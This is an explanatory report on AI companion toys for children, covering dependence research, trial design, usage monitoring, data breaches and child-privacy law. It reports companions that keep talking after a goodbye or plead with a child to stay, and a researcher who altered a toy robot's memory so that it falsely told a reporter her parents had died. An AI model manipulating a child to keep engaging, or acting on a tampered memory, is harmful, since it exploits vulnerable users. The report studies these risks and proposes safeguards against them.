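The older studies' findings about household life probably still apply. Siblings will also interrupt a child's play with a language-model toy, and a family vacation can still break the habit of using it. The older studies are a weaker guide to how long interest lasts. Penny, a girl in Cagiltay and colleagues' study, stopped using the robot when she ran out of books she liked, whereas a language model can always produce another story. That may postpone boredom, although some children tired of ELLA's pattern anyway. The older studies also can't show what happens when a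 child confides in a toy and it answers. Luka, for example, couldn't comment on a child's quarrel with Leila.

The Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies. According to Spichak, Luka was the only toy in those studies that people could buy. The 2026 trials use newer technology, but they last about as long as a school vacation.

### How close anyone has come to measuring dependence

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a robot could teach something or hold a child's interest, so they did not design their measures to assess dependence.

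| Study | Time with the product | Closest measure to dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and McEwen | Up to four years | Interviews about affection and about keeping the robot |
| Scassellati and colleagues | 30 days | Caregivers' daily rating of how easily the child joined in |
| Cagiltay and colleagues | Four weeks | Logs of how often and how long children read |
| Michaelis and Mutlu | Two weeks | Children's descriptions of the robot |
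| Antony and colleagues | Eight days | Ratings of how much children liked the robot |
| Xu and colleagues | One week | Usage logs and family interviews |
| *Octo's Adventure* | One week | Children's records of their emotions |

None of the measures in the last column distinguishes a child who loves a robot from one who can't sleep or see friends because of it. Two of the robots also limited how much children could use them. The autism robot played one session a day, and ELLA told at most four stories. These limits are sensible, but they prevent a study from finding out which children would otherwise have kept using the robot late into the night.

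There is at least one longer study of companion apps. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with people accounted for the link. We don't know whether the same holds for a six-year-old with a plush toy. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that another study's similar findings don't automatically apply even to adolescents.

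### A study that could measure it

A company that makes a talking bear for children aged 5 to 8 could recruit families who already want one and randomly assign them to two versions. Both would look the same, but one would hold conversations and the other would play recorded stories. Any difference between the groups would then come from the conversation rather than the bear's appearance. If the budget allows, the company could add a third group that waits for its bear, to see what either version displaces.

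The study would start a month before any bear arrives, so that researchers could tell whether a child's bedtime, for example, had changed since then. Parents would answer the same few questions every week about bedtime, friends and who comforted the child when something went wrong. Once a month a researcher would talk to the child, using pictures or drawings with the youngest, and could ask whom the child would tell if they were sad. This would test whether children take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up, a possibility that Emily Goodacre of the Cambridge team raises in the University of Cambridge announcement.

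Family conversation should be measured separately. *Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025) examined how parents and children talked while reading together with a robot. The bear study could record parents and children reading one book together each month without the bear in the room, which is less intrusive than a microphone in the kitchen. Both groups should get the same number of visits, because Murphy's reading habits show that a visit can cause a child to use the product.

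After three months, the company would switch off the conversation in one group's bears and the recorded stories in the other's for two weeks. Every child would keep the bear. A few tears on the first night would mean little. But if the children who lost the conversation were still sleeping badly in the second week, and those who lost the stories were not, that would be the best evidence of dependence so far. Parents must be able to end the pause at any time, and the researchers should count each early ending as a result.

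Researchers would turn the bear's conversation back on for another three months, then end it for good, with some warning. The bear would still tell recorded stories. Researchers would return one and three months later to check whether sleep and play had recovered, whether any benefit had lasted, and whether the child had moved on to another chatbot.

Software updates make this harder than it was in 2022. Cagiltay and colleagues updated their robots during the study, but only to fix faults, not to change the robots' behavior. A commercial bear might get a new model in week ten. The company would need to log the model, instructions, filters and memory settings for every conversation, and put the same test questions to each new version. It should also start families in different months, so that an April update reaches some children in their fourth week and others in their twentieth. This helps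 separate the effect of the update from the effect of time. Even a single version can treat two children differently. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that adapted to each autistic child, and a companion with conversational memory does something similar.

Families will drop out, and those who leave may be the ones whose data matter most. Suppose 200 children have the talking bear and 20 become dependent on it. If half of those 20 families quit, perhaps because the parents have thrown the bear out, and a fifth of the other families quit too, 154 children remain and 10 of them are dependent. The study would report a 6.5% rate of dependence when the true rate was 10%.

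*Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants and used a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and adjusts the results to match. The adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who left. A better plan is to ask every family at the start for permission to make one short call if they quit, and to keep measuring children who have stopped using the bear. The Character.AI researchers did the latter. Their main analysis included 108 people who no longer used chatbots, with their use recorded as zero.

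Such a study could still be useful even though the bear will probably have a different model by the end. Its memory, its goodbyes and its claims to miss the child may well stay the same across several models, and these are the things most worth testing. The study could begin with the first few hundred customers, so it need not delay the launch.

### When the companion goes away

Most children will probably stop using AI companions by themselves. Luka's owners stopped needing it once they learned to read, and about a quarter of respondents to the second Character.AI survey had given up chatbots altogether. Some of the teenagers on Reddit stopped when their lives offline improved. Makers need to do very little for these children beyond letting them stop, without sending messages that say the companion is lonely.

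A company may shut down while children are still using its robot. Embodied, an American company, sold a robot called Moxie to families with young children for about $800. In December 2024 it told customers that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and that Moxie would soon stop working because it relied on the company's servers for conversation. Parents posted videos of their children crying. Embodied later released software that let technically confident owners run the robot from their own computers.

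Luka's families were luckier, because the robot's basic functions worked without a server and it kept reading after its updates ended, though one family felt that it had been "cut off". Zhao and McEwen suggest that companies release a final update or open up some of the code when they discontinue a robot. With a language-model toy, however, nobody may be left to repair the guardrails. A bear that falls back on stored stories seems safer for a six-year-old than one that keeps chatting on software nobody maintains.

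A company that closes because it has run out of money can't pay to shut the service down carefully. So a company has to build and test the offline version before the first sale, and set aside enough money to keep the servers running through a notice period. No study shows how long that period should be. A few months would give parents time to prepare a child, and a child who relies on the companion time to find other companionship.

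When the company behind a robot closes, someone also has to explain to the child why the robot is leaving. On its last day, ELLA had only a goodbye story to offer. Andrew, the boy who decided that ELLA didn't want to talk to him, was thinking of that day and of the day when the software misheard him. A parent could tell the child in advance that the company is closing, that the robot didn't choose to leave and that she did nothing wrong. The maker can supply the words, and should make sure the robot doesn't contradict them by begging her not to forget it.

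Zhao and McEwen suggest having a little-used robot cheerfully propose that the family donate it to a school or library. Giving Luka to a cousin worked well for the one family that tried it. But a toy bear that remembers conversations could reveal one child's secrets to the next, so parents need a way to erase its memory that still works after the company shuts down its servers.

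## How to tell that a companion does no harm but does not help

Most children lose nothing when they get bored with a talking toy bear, but a lonely eight-year-old may lose a good deal if her parents bought it instead of signing her up for a drama club. The family has spent $99, and six months later she still eats lunch alone. If the bear has never said anything wrong, nobody will report an incident.

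A companion neither helps nor harms a child if evidence rules out both a worthwhile benefit and a meaningful harm. A companion that nobody has studied doesn't qualify, because its effects are unknown. Neither does one that takes up so much of a child's time that she stops seeing friends, because that is a harm.

### An app that teenagers liked and used

The clearest example comes from a therapy app called Kuamsha. *A Behavioral Activation Digital Intervention Incorporating Gamification and Peer Support* (Moffett, Pozuelo and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 195 people aged 15 to 19 in rural South Africa who had symptoms of depression. The app uses an interactive story to teach behavioural activation, a treatment in which people plan and carry out activities that tend to lift their mood. Trained students also phoned the teenagers to support them. A control group got an app with wildlife videos.

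| | Kuamsha | Wildlife videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent in the app | 3 h 34 min | 26 min |
| Acceptability rating (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.98 |
| Depression score at the start (0–27) | 8.62 | 8.40 |
| Depression score after 11 weeks | 7.13 | 7.55 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated Kuamsha's advantage at 0.37 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from an advantage of 1.96 points to a disadvantage of 1.22. At 24 weeks, the advantage was 0.11 points.

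Scores fell by about a point and a half among the teenagers given the Kuamsha app, but they also fell in the control group, which was given wildlife videos. People who join a study when they feel low often feel somewhat better later, whatever they are given. Everyone in this trial also got a smartphone and a chance to talk privately about their mental health, which some in the control group said they valued. Without the control group, a company could easily have advertised the app as a success, especially since four in five of the teenagers given it opened at least four of the six modules and a quarter kept using it after the programme ended.

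Without a control group, it is easy to credit a product with improvement it may not have caused. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults* reports that about a third of those who stayed active on a peer-support platform improved by a clinically meaningful amount. We don't know how many would have improved anyway, or what happened to those who left.

A companion can't help a child who doesn't use it, so engagement matters to that extent. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots' effectiveness varied with how much people engaged with them. But even when a product works, knowing how engaged a child was may add little to a prediction of that child's results. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing computational thinking in early childhood*, gave 125 kindergarten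 children in northern China apps that teach skills such as sequencing, while another 125 carried on as usual. After 12 weeks, the app group was ahead by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Within that group, a detailed engagement score explained only about 1.5% of the variation in results beyond what starting ability and background explained. Heavy use of a companion may also be a sign of dependence, and Neugnot-Cerioli warns against treating time spent as a proxy for value when the user is a child.

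Satisfaction is a poor guide too, because it can change quickly and doesn't measure whether young people feel less distressed. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* describes a study in which 74% of young people were satisfied with an app called Wayhaven right after using it, but only 65% a week later.

A company can learn even less from an absence of complaints. Parents complain when a companion toy swears or its battery dies. Hardly anyone complains that a child is as lonely as before, because parents can't see how lonely she would have been without the toy.

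### Turning a slogan into something testable

Toy makers could borrow a method from medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, publishes evidence standards for digital health products. The standards are voluntary and weren't written for toys, but NICE's *How to meet the standards* includes questions that a toy maker could also answer: what the product is for, who should benefit, what those people get now and what would change.

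If a product treats a condition, NICE wants at least one high-quality study, preferably a randomised trial, that compares it with care already in common use. NICE says only that engagement measures "may also be useful". According to its *Evidence standards tables*, only products in the tier that includes diagnosis and treatment must be proven effective in this way, but every product needs real-world evidence that people can get the benefits claimed for it. It seems fair to divide toys the same way, so that a bear sold to relieve anxiety faces a harder test than one sold to tell good stories.

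The claim that a companion "helps lonely children" is too vague to test. A maker could instead predict that, after three months, lonely children aged 7 to 9 who have its talking bear will score at least five points higher on a 100-point friendship questionnaire than similar children who have a plain bear. This prediction can be tested because it specifies the outcome, the children, the time frame and the comparison group.

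A trial of learning apps shows how much the comparator matters. Niklas, Birtwistle and colleagues (2024), in *Learning apps at home prepare children for school*, randomly assigned 500 German children, aged about five, to four groups for 168 days. Three groups got tablets to use at home, with literacy apps, number apps or other games. Many of the games differed only in content, so a memory game might use letters in one group, numbers in another and colours in the third. The children's average scores rose by this much:

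| Test | Literacy apps | Number apps | Other games | No tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active letter knowledge | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Passive vocabulary | 8.1 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The literacy apps clearly taught letters. But their maker could also have advertised an eight-point rise in vocabulary among the children who used them, even though children without a tablet gained seven points and those with the number apps gained nine. In the same trial, the number apps improved mathematical skills, which shows that a product used at home can help. Modest use seemed to be enough, as about four and a half minutes a day was associated with a gain of 0.1 SD. Niklas and colleagues note that few of the learning apps on sale have ever been evaluated.

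A good comparator separates the product's effect from the effects of anything that comes with it. *Secondary Benefits to Attentional Processing Through Intervention With an Interactive Maths App* describes a trial in Malawi in which children used a maths app in groups of 25, while ordinary classes had 70 to 80 pupils. Another group used tablets without the maths app, also in groups of 25, so the researchers could tell the app's effect from that of a smaller class. In a British trial, *Raising Early Achievement in Math With Interactive Apps*, one group used the apps in extra maths time and another used them within the normal amount, which separates the effect of the apps from that of extra teaching time. If a talking bear comes with a suggestion to play together every evening, the plain bear it is compared with should come with the same suggestion.

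A product looks more effective when it is compared with a weak alternative. In the meta-analysis of chatbots, the benefits were largest when the control group received only information. Even if a chatbot helps a lonely child more than a leaflet does, it may help less than a weekly club would.

A stronger comparator can also mislead if nobody knows whether it worked. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot with four online group-therapy sessions for 141 patients aged 13 to 17. Some of the researchers worked for Woebot's maker. The researchers decided in advance that the chatbot would count as no worse than group therapy if it was less than two points worse on a 24-point depression scale. It came out 0.67 points better, and the confidence interval extended to only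 0.96 points worse, so it passed easily. But depression scores fell by just under two points in both groups, and the trial had no untreated group. The hospital had also cut its usual six sessions to four to match the chatbot. The chatbot therefore did about as well as a short course of group therapy, but we can't tell how much either helped.

### When the result is "not significant"

If the bear's trial finds no statistically significant difference between the groups, there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or its data too variable to detect one, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't prove that the bear is useless, as critics may say, or that it is safe, as the company may say.

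To show that a companion neither harms nor helps, the company needs to set two numbers before the trial: the smallest benefit worth having and the largest harm anyone should tolerate. If the company sets them after seeing the results, it can call any gain worthwhile. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) shows how to use such limits to rule out effects large enough to matter.

People who know what a change feels like can help set the numbers. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients start to report feeling "slightly better" after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A toy maker could similarly ask parents how much the friendship score changes when a child seems a little less lonely.

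Say this produces a worthwhile gain of 5 points and a harm limit of −3. The harm limit is stricter because a toy bear is easy to do without. The researchers then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the talking bear and the plain one. They use 90% because this matches testing against each limit separately with a 5% error rate.

| Interval, in points | What it supports |
|---|---|
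| 6 to 10 | A worthwhile benefit |
| 1 to 4 | A real benefit, but too small to matter |
| −2 to 4 | Unhelpful without harm |
| −1 to 8 | No meaningful harm; benefit unknown |
| −6 to 2 | No worthwhile benefit; harm unknown |
| −6 to 8 | Neither question settled |
| −10 to −4 | Harm |

The intervals −2 to 4 and −6 to 8 are both centered on a gain of one point, and neither result would be significant in a conventional test. However, only the narrower interval is precise enough to answer the company's question.

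The Kuamsha trial is an example. If the smallest worthwhile improvement were two points, the margin used in the Woebot trial, the result for the whole group would narrowly rule it out. This is only an illustration, because Moffett and colleagues set no such limit and the two trials used slightly different scales. But most of the teenagers had mild symptoms. Among the 59 with moderate or worse symptoms, the interval ran from an advantage of 3.56 points to a disadvantage of 2.75, so both a useful benefit and a real harm remain possible. Moffett and colleagues reasonably want a larger trial to answer the question for this group.

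Even a narrow interval applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. They can't tell from a friendship questionnaire whether a child is sleeping less, so they need a separate limit for lost sleep, perhaps 15 minutes a night. They also have to look for individual children who become dependent, because these children may not noticeably change the average.

### How many children it takes

If friendship scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 10, a five-point gain is an effect of 0.5 SD. A trial needs about 64 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and about 393 in each to detect an effect of 0.2 SD. The number per group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in SDs, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many children.

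Ruling out harm can take more children than finding a benefit. If the talking bear makes no difference, the company needs about 140 children per group for an 80% chance of an interval that stays above −3. With 11 per group, the interval would be about 14 points wide, for example from −6 to 8. A company that has sold ten thousand bears should be able to find 280 willing families, but a start-up with its first prototype may not.

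Each child in a study adds less information when classmates take part together, because they share a teacher and tend to resemble each other. Wang and Liu allowed for this when they planned their trial. With 25 children per class and a correlation of 0.07 between classmates, they divided the sample size by 1 + (24 × 0.07), or 2.68. Their 250 children therefore provided about as much information as 93 children from different classes, which gave the trial roughly a 49% chance of detecting the effect they expected. They did find an effect, but small trials that detect one tend to overestimate its size. A study of children in separate homes mostly avoids this loss of information, except where siblings take part.

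### What the bear replaces

Displacement happens when using a product replaces sleep, play, reading or time with people. Vora, Helmi and colleagues (2021) reported something similar on a small scale in *Influence of a Socially Assistive Robot on Physical Activity, Social Play Behavior*. Six children aged 1 to 6 came to weekly half-hour sessions in a room full of toys and a wheeled robot. The robot was switched off for the first four sessions. In the next three, a researcher drove it up to the children, and it produced lights, sounds and bubbles for them.

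When the robot was on, the share of time the children spent interacting with it rose by about 11.5 percentage points. The share they spent with pretend-play toys, such as a play kitchen, fell by about 6 points, and the share they spent playing with each other fell by about 4.5 points. They also stood more. They seemed to interact more with adults, partly because they wanted more bubbles.

This did the children no obvious harm, and half an hour a week with a bubble machine is unlikely to affect their friendships. The cause is also uncertain, because the robot was always off first and on later, so the children may have changed as they got used to the room. The pandemic ended the study before the researchers could switch the robot off again. But if the same exchange happened every afternoon at home, it would be worth knowing about.

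There is still little evidence about AI companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented displacement in some groups but have not measured it as a causal effect across a population. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* examines whether users think a chatbot has displaced their offline social life. A six-year-old can't judge this, so her parents would have to keep a diary.

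Parents in both groups would note when the child slept and how long she spent with friends, family, books and screens. Two ordinary days a month would probably be enough. An hour with the bear may do her no harm if it replaces an hour of cartoons, but if it replaces an hour with her sister, a small gain in vocabulary may not make up for the lost time together.

The bear can also displace other help. Parents who buy one for a lonely child may put off talking to her teacher while they wait to see whether it works. In the Woebot trial, teenagers kept their place in the queue for individual treatment, which is a safeguard worth copying. The bear's maker could tell parents on the box not to wait before seeking other help.

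### Measuring one child

Parents care less about averages than about their own child. Suppose that Jonah, who is eight, scores 50 on the friendship questionnaire in September and 54 in December, after three months with the bear. The reliable change index compares a change like this with the amount that scores wobble when nothing has happened:

(x₂ − x₁) / (SD√(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ and x₂ are Jonah's two scores, SD is the standard deviation of scores among children, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it measured without error. The typical error in a single score is SD√(1 − r). The formula includes a 2 because both scores contain this kind of error.

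With an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the denominator is 5.66, so Jonah's four-point gain gives an index of 0.71. The usual threshold is 1.96, which a child whose loneliness hadn't changed would pass in either direction only 5% of the time. Jonah would have to gain just over 11 points to reach it. He may still be less lonely, but the questionnaire is too imprecise to distinguish a gain this small from measurement error. It couldn't confirm a five-point gain in a single child either, even though an average gain of that size would be worthwhile.

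Passing the threshold wouldn't show that the bear caused Jonah's improvement, since he might have made a friend at football. If a company tests 1,000 children whom its bear hasn't changed at all, about 25 of them will still appear to have reliably improved, and their parents could write sincere, glowing reviews.

An on-off design can give better evidence of whether the companion caused a change. If Jonah's parents bought the bear to help him settle at night, they could leave its conversation on for four of eight weeks, chosen by lot, and off for the other four, and write down how long he takes to fall asleep. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks out of eight, so if the bear made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that he would fall asleep faster in every "on" week than in any "off" week.

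The method works only for effects that come and go quickly. A child who has learned letters from an app won't forget them when his parents switch it off. This carry-over would make the "off" weeks look as good as the "on" weeks, so the app would seem useless. Carry-over can also make a useless product look good. Two teenagers in the Woebot trial said they missed the chatbot after losing access. If Jonah lies awake because he misses talking to his bear, the bear will seem to help him sleep when it has only made him miss it. His parents can leave out the first few nights after each switch, and should compare the "on" weeks with how he slept before he had the bear.

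### A date for the decision

A trial needs an end date, or a company can keep collecting promising evidence for as long as the product sells. NICE faced this problem when it allowed the health service to use four digital therapy products for people aged 5 to 18 with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood before it knew how well they worked. A draft of the guidance described "very limited evidence" for the five products then under review.

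The permission requires a professional to assess each child first and stay in regular contact. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for guided self-help digital cognitive behavioural therapy* also requires companies to ensure that data are collected and analysed, including on symptoms, quality of life and why children stop using the product. To find out whether a product works better than routine care, NICE recommends comparing its users with similar children assessed before it was introduced. NICE also warns that it can't recommend a product later unless the essential gaps in the evidence have been filled.

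NICE promised to review the guidance within four years, which would mean by February 2027. But in the overview, NICE (2023) says it will review the guidance if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. This rule is weaker because a company that gathers no evidence would never trigger a review. Toy makers should set a fixed review date less than four years away, because a five-year-old would be nine by then. They can bring the review forward if continuous monitoring after the sale gives them reason to, but they shouldn't postpone it.

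A company can also stop a trial early for futility, when the trial has little chance of finding the benefit it was designed to detect. Suppose the bear's trial has 64 children per group, and halfway through, those with the talking bear are one point worse off. For the final result to show a significant benefit, the benefit among the remaining children would have to be about eight points. Even if the bear's true benefit is five points, the chance of this is only about 12%. The company might set a rule in advance to stop the trial if that chance drops below 20%.

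Stopping then would save families some trouble but wouldn't show that the bear is harmless. The 90% interval at that point runs from about −5 to 3, which rules out a worthwhile gain but not a harm beyond the limit. The company should stop claiming a benefit and keep following the children who already have the bear.

The rule also has to be based on the right outcome. Moffett and colleagues set traffic-light criteria for moving to a larger trial. A green light required at least 70% of the teenagers to stick with the programme, and less than 50% meant red. Kuamsha, the programme they tested, got a green light. Those criteria suited a pilot, which was partly meant to test whether a larger trial was practical. But a company that used them to decide whether to keep selling would keep selling a product with no measurable effect.

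If the final result shows a worthwhile benefit without excessive harm or displacement, the company can continue. If the bear neither helps nor harms children, the company can stop claiming that it helps, or it can change the bear and test it again if it has a specific reason to expect a better result. An interval like −6 to 8 justifies a larger trial but not an advertisement. If the bear harms children, the company should stop selling it without waiting for the review date.

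### Does a toy have to help?

Vora and colleagues point out that the United Nations recognises play as a child's right, and they cite a description of play as something enjoyable that children do without a specific purpose. On this view, a talking bear works if the child likes it, and it is joyless to demand a trial before she can have one, just as it would be to expect a kite to improve her test scores.

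Makers of toys sold as fun shouldn't have to prove that the toys teach anything. If a child laughs at a toy bear's silly stories, her parents have got what they paid for. The easiest check is whether she still enjoys the bear after the novelty fades.

But companies make bigger promises about AI toys. Brookings notes that they say the toys will entertain, educate and comfort children. A parent who buys an AI bear for a lonely or anxious child is relying on the promise of comfort, and may put off finding other help. The company can test that promise in a trial or remove it from the box. If it removes the promise, it can skip the friendship questionnaire, but it still has to check how the bear affects bedtime.

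## How to monitor use after release without spying on families

A maker can find out that a child is losing sleep using only the start and end times of her conversations with her toy bear, without reading what she says. Nora, the ten-year-old who told her companion about her lonely lunches every evening, would show up in a list of late sessions weeks before anyone found an objectionable reply.

Suppose Nora's parents enter a bedtime of nine o'clock when they set up the companion. Over the next two weeks, it logs six conversations after nine, which exceeds the maker's limit of four. The software first adjusts the companion so that it finishes its story before nine and suggests saying goodnight. If the late conversations continue for two more weeks, an employee who can see when they happened, but not what was said, writes to Nora's mother. The employee mentions the late nights and suggests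 asking Nora how school is going, but doesn't call her dependent, because nobody at the company knows whether she is.

### From a signal to a decision

Late sessions are one of several signals worth watching. The thresholds below are examples that a maker would have to adjust to its own product.

| Signal | Who reviews it | Example threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | Software, then the safety team | Twice the child's own average, two weeks running | Shorten sessions, then contact the parent |
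| Late-night sessions | Software, then the safety team | Four nights in two weeks | End stories earlier, then contact the parent |
| Failed attempts to stop | Engineers | The companion keeps talking after 1 goodbye in 100 | Fix the fault or suspend the feature that causes it |
| Check-ins with child and parent | A child psychologist | Two worrying monthly answers in a row | Phone the parent |
| Complaints | The safety team, the same day | One credible report of serious harm | Suspend the feature for everyone during the investigation |
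| Change after a model update | A statistician | A rise in late sessions beyond a margin fixed in advance | Return to the old model |

A usage threshold can protect children only if the count is accurate. Miko 3's usage counter, for example, missed most of the time that PIRG's testers spent with the robot. Even an accurate count needs some human judgment, since a child in bed with chickenpox may use her AI bear heavily for three days.

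A child's failed attempt to stop using a companion can be due to a product flaw or a sign of dependence. If she says goodnight and the bear keeps talking, engineers can find the problem in the log and fix it. But if she tells her father she is giving up the bear and takes it out of the cupboard an hour later, the log will show an ordinary conversation, and only a check-in would reveal that she had tried to stop.

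Once a month, the maker could ask a parent whether the bear has delayed bedtime or kept the child from a friend. The child would answer her own version, pointing to faces if she can't read yet. Parents and children often report different things, so the psychologist should look at both answers and not average them. The bear shouldn't ask the questions itself, because even a reasonable question like "Would you miss me?" would sound like a plea to stay.

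Updates are easier to check, because the maker can compare two groups of families, and it can do this without identifying any child. Suppose it sends a new language model to 1,000 families chosen at random and leaves the other 9,000 on the old one. After two weeks, 7% of the children with the new model have passed the late-night threshold, compared with 4% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand updates, so the maker should go back to the old model and find out what changed.

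A recall is for faults that remain after a repair or that the company can't repair remotely. Even then, the company could offer to limit the bear to playing recorded stories, so that a child who loves it can keep it.

### Why the maker shouldn't be the only judge

A sales team might see a rise in late sessions as good news. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising loses some of it when a usage threshold leads to children using the product less. If the company sets the threshold itself, it can pick one that hardly any child will cross.

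Outsiders already check these products, mostly by buying one and talking to it. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports on a plush bunny for toddlers that gave sexualised responses to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Testers can learn what a toy says this way, but not how many toddlers use it late at night.

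An auditor would need the counts for each version of the software, the thresholds and the dates of any changes to them, and a record of what the company did each time a count passed its threshold. Auditors should be free to publish without the company's approval. They also shouldn't have to worry about losing next year's contract, so a regulator or a large retailer could choose the auditor and bill the company.

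Academic researchers need a way to invite families to take part in studies, including families whose children have not set off any alarm. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but this threshold excludes almost every toy maker.

### Three alarms in four are false

A maker may want to go further and use software to identify dependent children. Suppose that 2% of the bear's 10,000 owners are dependent, and that a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of the other children (its specificity). These accuracy figures are generous, because Nguyen and colleagues found no set-up that could reliably recognise compulsive return in adults' transcripts.

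| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not dependent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 children, 2% of whom are dependent, and flags 90% of the dependent children and 5% of the others. It would flag 670 children, but only 180 of them, or about 27%, would be dependent. False alarms outnumber real cases because most of the children aren't dependent. If 0.5% of the children were dependent instead of 2%, only about 8% of those flagged would be, and nobody yet knows the true rate.

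Running the detector every week adds false alarms. If its errors were independent from week to week, about 40% of the children who aren't dependent would set it off at least once in ten weeks. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same children, such as a girl who happily stays up late with her parents, who work evenings.

So the company's response has to do little harm to children who don't need it. Ending the story ten minutes earlier for all 670 children would barely affect the 490. A warning about dependence would needlessly worry those 490 families, and some would take away a toy that was doing no harm.

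A trained person could phone before any such warning is sent. If the caller recognised 80% of the flagged children who were dependent and cleared 90% of those who weren't, 193 children would remain flagged, of whom 144 (75%) would be dependent. But the two steps together would miss 56 of the 200 dependent children, and the calculation assumes that the caller doesn't repeat the detector's mistakes.

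The maker also has to find out what the detector misses. If psychologists assess only the flagged children, they learn how many alarms are false but nothing about the 20 dependent children the detector missed. A random sample of 500 unflagged children would contain about one of them. Measuring sensitivity is therefore expensive, and a company that advertises 90% sensitivity should say how many unflagged children psychologists assessed.

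### What strangers have been able to read

In January 2026 a woman who had pre-ordered two Bondu toys asked her neighbor, a security researcher, whether they were safe. The neighbor, Thacker (2026), recalls in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that the company made a solid first impression, with a safety section on its website and two certifications. His friend Joel Margolis then found a web page where anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's own control panel.

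The two researchers could read every conversation children had had with the toy. They could also see children's names and birth dates, relatives' names and the goals parents had set, and they could reboot the toys or update their software. In a letter to the company, US senator Hassan (2026) cites Wired and puts the total at more than 50,000 transcripts, from a toy for ages three to nine. Hassan's date of 10 January 2026 must be right, although Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, because the toy was already using GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

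Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the report. According to Thacker, the company's logs showed no unauthorised access apart from the researchers' own. Bondu had been deleting audio recordings automatically after a set period, which limited what a thief could have taken. But it still had the transcripts, and everyone on the team could open them because they all shared the customer support work. Parents had reason to object to that level of staff access even if no outsider ever got in.

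TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a larger exposure that came to light in October. In an investigation by The Verge, the researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service had also stored inferences about users, including that one 52-year-old woman had difficulty trusting family members and "currently feels isolated". Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages from users asking about death.

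He could also change what the robots said. With a reporter's consent, he altered her robot's memory, and the robot told her that her parents had died in a car accident. A fault like that justifies turning off conversation on every robot until the company has fixed the problem.

A dependence detector would create the same kind of record as the Eiliko profiles, in effect a searchable list of lonely children. The maker should store the detector's flags separately from names and addresses and delete each flag once somebody has dealt with it.

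It may also take outsiders to establish whether a leak happened. TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026) reports that US Senate offices found an unsecured database involving Miko's audio responses, but Miko said customer data had not been publicly accessible.

### The rules on voices and retention

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs the data that online services collect from children under 13 and usually requires a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* gives 22 April 2026 as the deadline for companies to comply. The amended rule counts voiceprints as personal information, according to BBB National Programs' *Reminder*. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include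 AI training consent requirement* (2025) says the FTC also expects companies to get consent before training AI on children's data.

*Data retention and deletion requirements*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lets companies keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. The rule also bars them from keeping it indefinitely. The version EdLaw reproduces requires them to publish a written policy explaining why they need the data and when they will delete it.

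In a 2017 policy statement, the FTC promised not to act against a company that records a child's voice without prior parental consent, provided the recording only replaces typed words and the company deletes it immediately after use. The company must still give notice that it records. It would lose this protection if it kept the audio to check whether a child sounded upset.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) makes long-term monitoring harder but not impossible, because companies may keep children's data only for the specific purposes for which they collected it. In the consultation, technology companies' associations asked for exceptions for purposes such as safety, and one education group wanted the rule to leave room for longitudinal research. The rule records these requests but keeps the limit. So a maker that wants to follow children's bedtimes for six months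 should tell parents this at the start and give a date for deletion. It can't keep old transcripts just in case they become useful later.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but it doesn't set a number of days either. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, although countries may lower that age to 13. A recording of an identifiable child is personal data, and stricter rules apply if software uses her voice to identify her or if she talks about her health.

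ELLA credited Susan with her sibling's answer. A toy that recognised each child's voice would avoid this mistake, but it would need a voiceprint, which is sensitive data in both the US and Europe. Having the child press a picture of herself before she starts would be less accurate but much less intrusive.

### What parents should be able to read

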